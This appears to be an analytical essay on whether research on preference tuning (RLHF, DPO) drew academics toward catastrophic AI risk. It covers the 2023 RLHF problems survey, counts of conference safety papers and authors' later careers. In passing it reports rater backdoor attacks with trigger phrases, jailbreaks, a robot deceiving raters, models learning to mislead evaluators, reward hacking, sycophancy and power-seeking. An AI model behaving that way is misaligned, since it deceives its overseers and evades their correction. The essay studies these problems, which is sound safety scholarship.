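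Wang and colleagues found better evidence that harmlessness is distinct from ability. They compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with a test of whether a model gives in to forbidden requests disguised by jailbreaks. After they adjusted for general knowledge, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The likely range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but both tests seem to measure a common tendency to go along with harmful requests. Some of those requests could concern weapons, so this work can bear on catastrophic misuse.

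The scores still need careful interpretation. AgentHarm's main score doesn't count refusals separately, so a model that lacks the ability to finish a harmful task may look safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on a test of graduate-level science, had the highest safety score, 0.89. Low ability can't fully explain the scores, though, because Mistral Nemo was weaker still and scored only 0.35. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on tests of answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. A tuning method can therefore also raise a harmlessness score just by making a model refuse more often. The main SimPO benchmarks didn't focus on refusal, so this defence applies better to papers on harmlessness than to papers on chat quality.

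Another defence is that a system people can control has to follow instructions, which is close to Christiano's definition of alignment. Ren and colleagues also had results on this. Chat models' scores on IFEval, which checks simple requirements such as a word count, had a 57.8% correlation with ability. RuLES gives a model rules to keep during a conversation. The correlation was 41.6% for its basic version and only 16.1% for the version in which users try to trick the model into breaking a rule. Following instructions under pressure is therefore partly separate from ability, and bigger models don't gain it automatically. A researcher who cares about control can measure it with tests like the adversarial version of RuLES, whereas AlpacaEval mostly measures how well a model answers a cooperative user.

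A researcher's choice of benchmark is only weak evidence of what they care about. Meng and colleagues chose three of the most popular benchmarks, partly because so many others used them, and a student worried about losing control of AI would probably have reported AlpacaEval scores too.

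## The 2023 paper on open problems of RLHF

In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Casper and colleagues published a survey of the problems with RLHF that drew on more than 250 papers. Of the 32 researchers, 29 worked at universities. Their survey is a natural place to look for signs that preference alignment was leading academics towards catastrophic risk, because writing it required them to think about how RLHF fails and what those failures could lead to.

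### From a forum post to a survey

The survey grew partly out of a forum post. In early 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French organisation EffiSciences, listed 20 problems in *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023). Some already affected chatbots, such as prompts that got round ChatGPT's safeguards. Others concerned far more powerful systems. RLHF needs examples of bad behaviour to penalise, for instance, and Segerie thought that on large enough tasks these might include killing someone. In a footnote he wrote that even direct human feedback, with no reward model in between, would probably lead to an AI takeover. He worried less about other problems, and thought it would be fairly easy to train a system as capable as ChatGPT to let people switch it off.

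Segerie, who described himself as a junior alignment researcher, said he had once thought RLHF was a fairly good way to give an AI system the right goal. He now thought it "distracts people from the core issues". This is a version of the diversion view, except that the people he had in mind were already working on safety.

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, and Xander Davies, at Harvard, led the survey. The team consulted Segerie's post, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, while designing it, and a comment under the post later called the survey "the polished version". Segerie became a coauthor, one of twenty-five people who helped to plan or write the survey. Five others advised. The team thanked two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. People already worried about advanced AI therefore supplied some of the survey's material and support.

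### Tractable problems and fundamental ones

Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems by the part of training in which they arise.

| Part of training | Tractable | Fundamental | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Raters make mistakes because they are tired or rushed |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | One score has to stand for people who disagree |
| Policy (the model that RLHF trains) | 4 | 2 | The model's answers become less varied |
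| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | The policy drifts towards answers that the reward model scores badly |

If a reward model learns only from old comparisons, its scores become unreliable as the language model moves towards new kinds of answers. Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps, but answers that the reward model underrates gradually disappear from the data, so people stop seeing them and can't correct the mistake.

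A problem is tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

One tractable problem is that raters may not see enough. In an earlier experiment, researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Showing raters everything the robot can observe would fix this, although it may be hard to present all of it clearly.

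Another problem is that a rater could sabotage the model. Anthropic had let raters talk to its models about anything they liked. A malicious rater could prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase came up, and the model might learn to misbehave in response to it. Casper and colleagues didn't know how practical this attack was, but a similar attack had worked on another kind of training using very few examples. Companies can defend against it by choosing raters carefully and checking their work.

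One fundamental problem is that comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose raters choose between two kinds of answer. Kind A is always worth 1, and kind B is worth 10, but raters notice B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. Even if the overlooked answers count as zero, B averages 4. Raters still pick A in 60% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and training favours the worse kind. DPO learns from the same comparisons and would also favour A. Ratings on a scale would show how much better B is, but they take more effort and vary more between raters. Casper and colleagues thought that every form of feedback involves some such trade-off.

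The second example is that hard tasks are difficult to judge. In one study, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues expected this to get worse with systems more capable than people, because nobody can easily predict how people will misjudge such systems, so nobody can correct for it.

The team called its distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft and described five of its classifications as marginal. It listed models' weakness to deliberate attack as tractable, while noting that attempts to guarantee resistance had failed in practice. It listed the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, though anyone who pays people to label data faces the same choice. So a fundamental problem is one that RLHF can't remove, and some of these problems only add expense.

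### How much of the survey concerns catastrophe

Four of the 23 descriptions look ahead to AI that people can't oversee or that works against them:

- People can't evaluate a superhuman system's work.
- People can be misled, so training may reward a model for misleading them.
- A model can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it received was correct.
- Agents trained by reinforcement learning may seek power.

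A fifth, on reward hacking, adds that it becomes more likely as agents become more capable. All five are on the fundamental list.

The paper links everyday faults to loss of control most clearly in its passage on power. Casper and colleagues argued, under the heading "Optimal RL agents tend to seek power", that agents have a reason to gain power because it helps with almost any goal. Their examples were sycophancy and a chatbot that RLHF gives a reason to "influence human interlocutors in order to avoid conversations about challenging topics". A reader who tunes chatbots could recognise both. But steering a conversation is very different from resisting shutdown, and the mathematical results they cited concern ideal agents, which trained chatbots are not.

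The rest of the survey is mostly about current systems. Its statement that even superhuman programs can "fail catastrophically" is about opponents built to exploit a program's weaknesses. The team left out Segerie's remarks about AI takeover and his "sharp left turn", the idea that a system's abilities might suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. They explained this emphasis by saying they had chosen to examine RLHF as a practical tool, partly to spread knowledge among people in industry.

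This arrangement may limit how many researchers the survey draws to catastrophic risk. An academic looking for a project will find 13 tractable problems, each with a suggested remedy, and can work on almost any of them without thinking about catastrophe. The links to catastrophic risk are in the problems that improvements to RLHF can't solve. To pursue those, a student has to be willing to move away from RLHF, but the survey's most natural readers want to improve it.

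### Layered safety and disclosure

Because RLHF can't fix everything, Casper and colleagues recommended combining several safety measures with different weaknesses, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous output in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three, but if their misses overlap, as many as one in ten could. They warned that measures with unrelated weaknesses may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's faults also occur in other kinds of machine learning.

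Some of the measures proposed in the paper would improve RLHF itself, such as having AI systems help raters or judging each step of a model's reasoning. DPO, then two months old, was among the supervised methods listed as possible supplements to or replacements for reinforcement learning. Its other recommendations include attacking models to find weaknesses, independent audits, and interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings. According to the paper, AI feedback can't solve alignment by itself, because someone would first have to align the AI that gives the feedback. In three experiments it cites, AI and human judgements disagreed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

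They also proposed that companies tell the public, or at least auditors, how they had used RLHF:

- how they chose and trained raters, and what kind of feedback they collected;
- how they fitted the reward model and handled disagreement between raters;
- how they tested the finished model, including for risky abilities such as deceiving people;
- what audits they had done, what failures they expected and how they would monitor the model after release.

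When a forum reader asked whether openness mattered more for RLHF than for other safety methods, the team replied that the main advantages of openness weren't unique to RLHF, but that the list contained items specific to it. The GPT-4o rollback two years later is a good argument for such a list. OpenAI didn't explain how it had used thumbs-up ratings as a reward until after the update had failed. An auditor who had known this beforehand could have asked about sycophancy, though it's not certain that anyone would have.

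### What the authors had worked on before

The survey's own references show who had already written about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, manipulate people or fail despite superhuman ability.

| Affiliation in 2023 | Authors | Had already written on these subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 8 | 3 (Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Wang) |
| Berkeley | 4 | 2 (Carroll, Dragan) |
| Cambridge | 4 | 3 (Krasheninnikov, Krueger, Langosco) |
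| Harvard | 3 | 0 |
| ETH Zurich | 3 | 0 |
| Columbia, Cornell Tech, New York University, North Carolina, Southern California, Stanford and Sussex | 7 | 1 (Pfau) |
| Apollo Research, EffiSciences and independent | 3 | 1 (Segerie) |

Segerie is in the last column because of his forum post, and the others are there because of papers, some written years before ChatGPT. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan helped develop a theory of machines that assist a person without being told the person's goal. In 2020 David Krueger co-wrote a research agenda on "human existential safety", and Casper wrote about weaknesses that future superintelligent systems might have. Lauro Langosco and Jacob Pfau showed in 2022 that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal outside its training conditions.

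About a dozen of the other authors had worked on learning from feedback, reward models or related subjects. Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, for example, had been teaching robots from people's preferences since at least 2018. The survey cites little or no earlier work by the remaining ten or so, who may have been new to the subject or may have published little. The table probably misses some people who were already concerned about advanced AI, since it shows zero for Harvard even though the survey's acknowledgements include Harvard's safety group.

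For the people who led and advised the project, the evidence mostly favours the common-cause view. Casper, Krueger, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell had written about misaligned AI before academics took up RLHF in large numbers, and RLHF gave them a timely subject. Bıyık and Sadigh fit the gateway view better because they worked on preferences first, but advising on one survey doesn't amount to taking up catastrophic-risk research. The gateway view is most plausible for the junior authors, some of whom later joined safety institutes and AI companies. But safety-minded colleagues and student groups may have influenced them, rather than the work of tuning models.

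### Reception and a larger successor

The survey reached both safety readers and ordinary machine-learning researchers. Casper and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023 and presented it as a poster in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They also announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* (2023) opened with the survey and retold its story of the robot hand, but cautioned that the robot hadn't been aware of the people it fooled. Maginative's *RLHF In the Spotlight*, written for a general technology audience, reported that relying on RLHF alone had fundamental limitations.

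Forum readers were pleased to have the arguments in one place. One had previously found mostly short, informal answers about RLHF's problems, and thought the survey was now probably the best source on them. Another agreed with much of it but complained that it omitted several key papers, including some of the reader's own. These readers already followed AI safety, so their praise doesn't show that the survey changed the minds of academics who didn't. Citations wouldn't prove that either, because a paper on making chatbots more helpful can mention RLHF's limitations in its opening paragraph and not return to them.

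After finishing the survey, Casper wrote in a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that RLHF had so far been most prominent for advancing AI's abilities, not as a stepping stone to better safety methods. The team took no position on whether this was good or bad. But the longer Casper studied RLHF, he wrote, the less certain he was that its use in deployed models was a sign of health in a safety-focused field. Many of the failures had got past companies' own tests. Studying RLHF deepened his concern, as the gateway view would predict, but he was already concerned before.

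In April 2024 a larger group published a successor that covered RLHF as one subject among many. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) described 18 challenges and posed more than 200 research questions about the scientific understanding of language models, the methods used to build and deploy them, and their effects on society. Usman Anwar led the work, and Krueger, who had advised on the 2023 survey, was the last author. Casper, Langosco, Javier Rando, Tomasz Korbak and Peter Hase also worked on both papers.

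The new contributors are more interesting for the gateway view. They include Danqi Chen of Princeton, who co-wrote the SimPO paper on preference tuning, which came out the following month. Ruiqi Zhong and He He also contributed, and would soon help to show that RLHF can teach models to mislead evaluators. By 2024, then, academics who studied language models were willing to contribute to a long agenda on safety. But Chen's SimPO paper used the usual tests of chat quality, so contributing didn't mean that a researcher's other work would change.

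### The fundamental problems in 2026

None of the ten fundamental problems has gone away, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. The two about human judgement look worse than they did in 2023. Casper and colleagues had to argue partly by analogy that RLHF rewards a model for misleading people, but Wen and colleagues have since measured this effect with real evaluators. Debate helps people judge answers they couldn't check alone, but it has helped less on tasks other than questions about a story hidden from the judge.

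The two problems about the cost of feedback have changed. Many academics now use comparisons chosen by AI models, as Meng and colleagues did, or ratings of single answers, as KTO does. This makes feedback cheaper, but a thumbs-up contains no more detail than a comparison, and AI judges have biases. The two problems about values are inherent, so they remain. A single score still can't represent people who want different things, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that this is a difficulty for alignment under any training method.

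Reward models still generalise badly, and models still exploit them. Some companies instead reward models for passing automatic tests, which avoids the problem of human judgement and is not RLHF as the survey defined it, but models exploit those tests too. Reward hacking is therefore a problem for reinforcement learning generally, and what someone learns about it from tuning chatbots applies beyond them.

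The last two are harder to judge. One is that a model can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards. Most of the recent experiments used incorrect rewards, so they provide little evidence about this. The other is power-seeking. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's report that models that had learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways, which Golechha and colleagues found only inconsistently in public models.

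## Counts of safety papers at conferences

If working on RLHF and DPO made many academics worry about catastrophic AI risk, some of them should have published on it. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work at a few large annual conferences, which makes it fairly easy to count, and several teams have done so since the start of 2025. None of them was studying how RLHF or DPO affected the field, so their totals need some interpretation.

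### Growth from 2020 to 2025

The most detailed count is in *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, who wanted to know whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society.

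A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A second model then classified the safety and ethics papers by whether that concern was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. They dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 2,182 of the 3,172 papers first classified as safety.

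| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size over these years, so the share of safety papers is a better guide than the count. That share rose about 13-fold, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

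The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024. If safety papers had kept their 2023 share, there would have been about 216 in 2024 instead of 580. Most of the papers accepted in 2024 were written between summer 2023 and summer 2024, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first DPO paper had all appeared, so it isn't possible to separate their effects by timing.

Research on AI safety in a wider sense was already growing before many academics took up RLHF. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose search ended on 1 November 2023, found that the number of papers had been rising since 2016, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. The papers most often addressed the risk of noise and outliers in data, such as mislabelled training examples. Many others dealt with the safe control of learning agents or with attacks on classifiers. Their definition of safety was much broader than Silva and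 Oduro's, so the two sets of numbers can't be joined into one series.

### What the safety papers were about

The second model also gave each safety paper one main topic out of 19.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
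| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed agents) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Seven other topics | 81 | 3.7% |

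The topics most plainly about catastrophe are scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, control, and biorisk. Together they account for 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of safety research. Alignment training had about 14 times as many papers. Silva and Oduro pointed out that this is odd for a field that is explained to the public in terms of catastrophic risk.

It is harder to say how many of the papers in these figures are about RLHF or DPO. Silva and Oduro don't mention either method in the main text or the appendices, and when they published the study they hadn't released their instructions to the models or their topic definitions. The rules they do give could support classing these papers as safety or as general machine learning. Their definition of safety includes alignment, and alignment training has its own topic. But they assign work on performance to general machine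 learning, and they count a paper as safety only if safety is at least an equal goal. A classifier could reasonably put the SimPO paper, for example, in either class, because the paper discusses harmlessness but mostly tests chat quality.

The total of 398 papers in six years seems too low to include all the work on preference tuning, since thousands of conference papers were about language models in 2025 alone and variations on DPO were popular. If so, the alignment-training papers are mostly those presented as safety research, and the rest are counted under general machine learning. Some of the 398 may not concern preferences. Alignment training is the only topic in Silva and Oduro's group "Capability Control & Unlearning", so it may include papers on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model.

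The classification has no separate topic for reward hacking. A paper on overoptimization, such as the Cambridge study of reward-model ensembles, could have been classified under alignment training or under reliability, and the safety count excludes reliability papers. The count ends in 2025, so it also misses the public experiments on whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour, which came out in 2026.

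The model classed some research on preference tuning as ethics. Silva and Oduro mention work presented in 2025 which found that alignment training harms speakers of African American English, and which framed that harm as an ethical problem. A researcher who finds a fault like this in preference tuning can therefore move into studying discrimination. Preference tuning would have caused that move, as in the gateway view, but the move would not be towards catastrophic risk.

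The abstracts seldom explain what danger the work is meant to prevent. Only 17% of those on alignment training and 2% of those on interpretability mention harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, but they also found that 37% of safety abstracts name no harm of any kind. These abstracts present the work as a technical problem, much as the university teams' papers on ensembles and DPO did.

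Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing or constraining models, which includes alignment training and red-teaming, rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro give no separate yearly figure for alignment training. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

Some topics' shares of safety papers fell even though their paper counts did not. Agent foundations dropped from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so its count went from six to about eight. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to more than 400 while its share fell. The counts give no sign that researchers left theoretical work for tuning, though a supporter of the diversion view might cite the falling share of theoretical work as evidence that they did.

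### How far to trust the labels

To check their labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of the papers. On whether to keep a paper in the study at all, the two models agreed 98% of the time. On whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, they agreed 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

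κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.46. With 85% observed agreement, this implies about 72% agreement by chance, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. Chance agreement was so high because 77% of the papers passed this test, so two models that mostly answered "yes" at random would often have matched. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.79.

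One of the two researchers then reviewed the 34 disputed cases and agreed with the original label in 29. This supports the original labels, but the researcher judged from the same titles and abstracts as the models, and nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both might have made the same mistake. The 0.46 figure also covers ethics and safety papers together, so reliability for safety papers alone could be higher or lower.

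This weakness matters a good deal here because whether a DPO paper counts as safety research depends on how much its authors seem to care about safety, and the models agreed least on that judgement. They agreed more when assigning papers to groups of topics (κ = 0.83), so the relative numbers of interpretability and alignment training papers are more trustworthy than the number of safety papers.

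The count also leaves out workshop papers, journals, preprints, company reports, and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test for dangerous capabilities would fit naturally in a benchmark track, and companies often publish their own results in reports about their models. There must be more than 28 papers on the four catastrophic topics, perhaps many more. But many DPO papers also appeared only as preprints or at workshops, so a fuller count could make the gap between the two kinds of work narrower or wider.

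The count of safety papers changes greatly with the definition of safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller sorted papers from many of the same conferences into safety and ethics, and counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva and Oduro's collection contained 1,882 of these safety papers, but their model had classed only 27.3% of them as safety. It had classed most of the others as reliability (31.0%) or general machine learning (32.1%). The two studies agreed much more on ethics, at 81.1%.

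### Authors who wrote one paper

Roytburg and Miller also counted researchers, starting with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. The safety terms included "human feedback" and "reward hacking". They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about safety or ethics. They told it to accept, for example, a new method that makes language models less likely to generate harmful content, so harmlessness training counted as safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

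| Authors whose papers used | All authors | With two or more papers | Share with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms only | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Ethics terms only | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Terms from both lists | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |
| Total | 20,690 | 4,564 | 22% |

78% of the authors appear only once. Many of them may have worked on safety only briefly, like a student who joins a project on reward models, publishes a paper from it, and goes back to another subject. If that is typical, contact with safety research at a conference usually doesn't lead to a lasting interest in it, and the gateway view applies to a minority at most.

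An author might also appear only once for more ordinary reasons. Safety research grew so fast that most of its authors arrived recently. By Silva and Oduro's count, 85% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 came out in the last two of those years, and someone who published a first paper in 2025 has hardly had time for a second. Roytburg and Miller's data also lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, which together accepted more than 8,600 papers that year.

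The low figure for safety-only authors is partly an effect of how authors were sorted. Someone who writes a second paper that uses an ethics term moves into the "both lists" row, so the people who publish most are the least likely to remain in the first row. Roytburg and Miller also do not give a comparable figure for other subjects. AI papers often have long lists of authors, including students who later leave research, and it may be normal for most people who publish on a topic to do so only once.

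An author with two papers counted as safety hasn't necessarily changed topic either. Both papers could be on RLHF, or the first could be on DPO and the second on scheming. The totals don't distinguish between these cases, although the author changed topic only in the second.

The rest of their study examines co-authorship. Among pairs of authors who had written a paper together, 83.1% were in the same camp, safety or ethics. This rose to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. Of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the labels at random, so the divide explains only a little of this concentration, which mostly reflects how research networks are built.

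None of this can show whether people who tune models work with people who study catastrophe, because both groups are classed as safety researchers. The network also excludes anyone with only one paper, because Roytburg and Miller thought it would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. They acknowledged that their conclusions may not represent newcomers well, and the gateway view is about newcomers.

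### Universities compared with companies

Counts by institution show how much of the work came from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 at six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study divides each joint paper among its authors' institutions to avoid counting it several times, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

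On this measure, universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability out of 3,578, or about 12%, and companies produced 255 out of 1,527, or about 17%. (An appendix lists the totals as 3,140 and 1,272, but those figures exclude the safety papers.) Safety was a smaller share of the universities' output even though Strauss and colleagues defined it broadly enough to include most preference tuning. Their alignment category covers RLHF and anything that makes a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", as well as deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. A paper on better chat answers and one on AI that seeks power would therefore be counted together.

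They also searched titles and abstracts for specific words. One group of search terms (sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and reward hacking) matched 16 university papers, fewer than one in 200. Sycophancy and reward hacking are the kind of failure that should worry academics if the gateway view is right. The search would have missed a paper that only used the word "overoptimization", and the six universities are a small part of academia. Still, few researchers at these leading universities had named such failures in a title or abstract up to March 2025.

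The database has gaps. For example, it lacks OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which introduced many academics to RLHF and which the team said had 13,000 citations. It contains only an earlier announcement of the same work, with no citations recorded.

Strauss and colleagues think concern about existential risk shaped research at the companies first, then entered academia through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, both of which opened before ChatGPT. This would mean that researchers could come to study catastrophic risk without first working on preference tuning. Strauss and colleagues offer their account as an interpretation and didn't measure it.

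### The growth of reinforcement learning

Since RLHF uses reinforcement learning, a surge of RLHF work might show up as a surge in reinforcement-learning papers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used a program to extract keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences between 2017 and 2025, and found no surge in reinforcement learning's share of papers. The number of reinforcement-learning papers increased every year, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences were growing too, so the share went only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

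Papers on language models increased far more suddenly than papers on reinforcement learning, from fewer than 340 a year until 2022 to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, nearly a fifth of everything the five conferences accepted. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that reinforcement learning sped up a little in 2024 and 2025, and suggested that RLHF and research on reasoning were responsible, but they didn't test this. Their count is even less useful for judging DPO's effect, because an academic who switched to it from PPO might drop out of the reinforcement-learning figures while still working on preferences.

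Khanbayov and Kurban's data are more useful for the largest safety topic, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained model. Papers on it went from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban attributed the demand for this research to language models, because people want to understand systems they are starting to use in medicine, law and national security. That is a common-cause explanation, since it doesn't require researchers to have experience with preference tuning.

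### Which view the totals fit

The common-cause view fits the overall growth best. The number of safety papers jumped in 2024, a year after the number of papers on language models did, and more than a third of the safety papers are on interpretability, which people can study without a preference dataset. Red-teaming is less clear. Much of it consists of getting chatbots to break rules they learned partly through preference tuning, so RLHF gave these researchers something to attack. But most of them could attack a company's finished model without tuning one themselves.

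Under the safety heading, academics and companies published far more on training models to behave than on scheming, control or biological weapons, as the diversion view claims. These proportions don't show whether the training work took people away from the other topics. The 398 papers on alignment training are 0.6% of everything the ten conferences accepted, and if most DPO papers are in general machine learning, the researchers who wrote them probably weren't choosing between DPO and catastrophic risk.

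The gateway view gets the least support, though the totals set a rough limit on how often it could be true. If each of the 28 papers on the four catastrophic topics had six authors and nobody wrote two of them, that would be 168 people in six years, at companies and universities together. Even if all of them had started in preference tuning, which is very unlikely, they would be a small group beside the thousands who published on language models. Other researchers from preference tuning may have moved into scalable oversight, which had 113 papers, or published in places that Silva and Oduro didn't count.

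Counts of papers or authors can't show how many researchers moved from preference tuning to catastrophic risk, because different movements can produce the same totals. Suppose that 100 people worked on preference tuning and 10 on scheming in 2023, and that by 2025 the numbers were 300 and 30. Perhaps 20 of the original 100 moved to scheming while 220 newcomers took up preference tuning. Or perhaps none of them moved, 200 newcomers took up preference tuning, and the 20 new scheming researchers came from physics or had been reading about AI risk for years.

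Silva and Oduro have promised to release their labels for each paper. Researchers could combine the labels with author lists to find who had published on alignment training before publishing on scheming or oversight, and compare them with authors who started in other areas.

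## Where the authors of RLHF and DPO research went next

Unlike paper counts, a researcher's career can show the order in which they took up different subjects. This section compares the 32 people who wrote the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems with the six people at Stanford who had written the DPO paper two months earlier (Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell, Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn).

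### Where 17 of the survey's authors work

The table sorts the survey's authors by the latest position that they, their employers or organisations they work with had published, as of October 2026. It follows a simple rule:

- A job on a safety team at an AI company, or at an institute devoted to AI safety, counts as safety.
- Any other job at an AI company counts as other company work.
- A university post counts as university, even in a centre that studies AI safety.
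- Someone with both a university post and a safety job counts under safety.

| Position | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team or institute | 9 | Carroll, Davies, Dragan, Korbak, Lindner, Marks, Rando, Scheurer, Segerie |
| Other AI company | 2 | Gilbert, Peng |
| University | 6 | Casper, Christoffersen, Freedman, Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Shi |
| Not yet classified | 15 | Anwar, Bıyık, Chen, Damani, Freire, Hase, Krasheninnikov, Langosco, Michaud, Nadeau, Pfau, Sadigh, Siththaranjan, Slocum, Wang |

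Nine of the 17 classified authors (53%) work in safety. This count leaves out the 15 people in the last row, many of whom have probably made their current jobs public. Among all 32, the number in safety could be anywhere from 9 to 24 (28% to 75%), depending on where those 15 went.

The 17 aren't a random sample either. They include 14 of the first 16 people on Casper and colleagues' author list but only three of the last 16. People listed earlier usually did more of the work, so they may have cared more about the subject. The share in safety may therefore be lower among the rest.

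The university row is the least certain because some of the people in it may have changed jobs since their pages were written. FAR AI's page *Claudia Shi* lists her as a doctoral student at Columbia, and Christoffersen calls himself a doctoral student at MIT, but neither page has a date. Freedman's site, *Rachel Freedman*, is also undated. The information on David Krueger comes from a 2024 copy of *David Krueger*, a page on the site of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

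The count doesn't include the six DPO authors, so it can't show whether people who wrote about RLHF's failures moved to safety more often than people who improved preference training. Adding them would provide only limited evidence. Even if three in ten DPO researchers generally ended up on safety teams, there would be a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that none of these six did. Ermon, Manning and Finn were also professors, who often keep their posts whatever they come to think about AI. Rafailov's 2024 study of overoptimization in DPO shows that he kept working on preference methods, for technical reasons.

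Even a large gap between the two groups would be hard to interpret, because the survey's authors chose to write about what goes wrong with RLHF. Suppose one preference researcher in ten was always going to join a safety team, and those researchers were ten times as likely as the others to help write a survey like this one. Out of every 100 researchers, those 10 would have a combined weight of 100 and the other 90 a combined weight of 90. The 10 would then make up 100/190 of the survey's authors, which is also 53%, even though preference research changed nobody's mind in this example.

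### Preference work before a safety job

Tomasz Korbak's work came in the order that the gateway view predicts. His doctorate at the University of Sussex was on RLHF, and Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 paper of his on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The FAR AI page *Tomek Korbak* lists a March 2023 paper on training models with comments that people write in ordinary language. Models trained this way wrote better summaries than models trained on human-written summaries. This work was about output quality, and a critic could have called it product research.

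Tomek Korbak's later jobs were in AI safety. According to the MATS fellowship's profile of him, he worked on honesty training at Anthropic and then on AI control at the UK AI Security Institute. He now works at OpenAI on monitoring AI agents for signs of misalignment.

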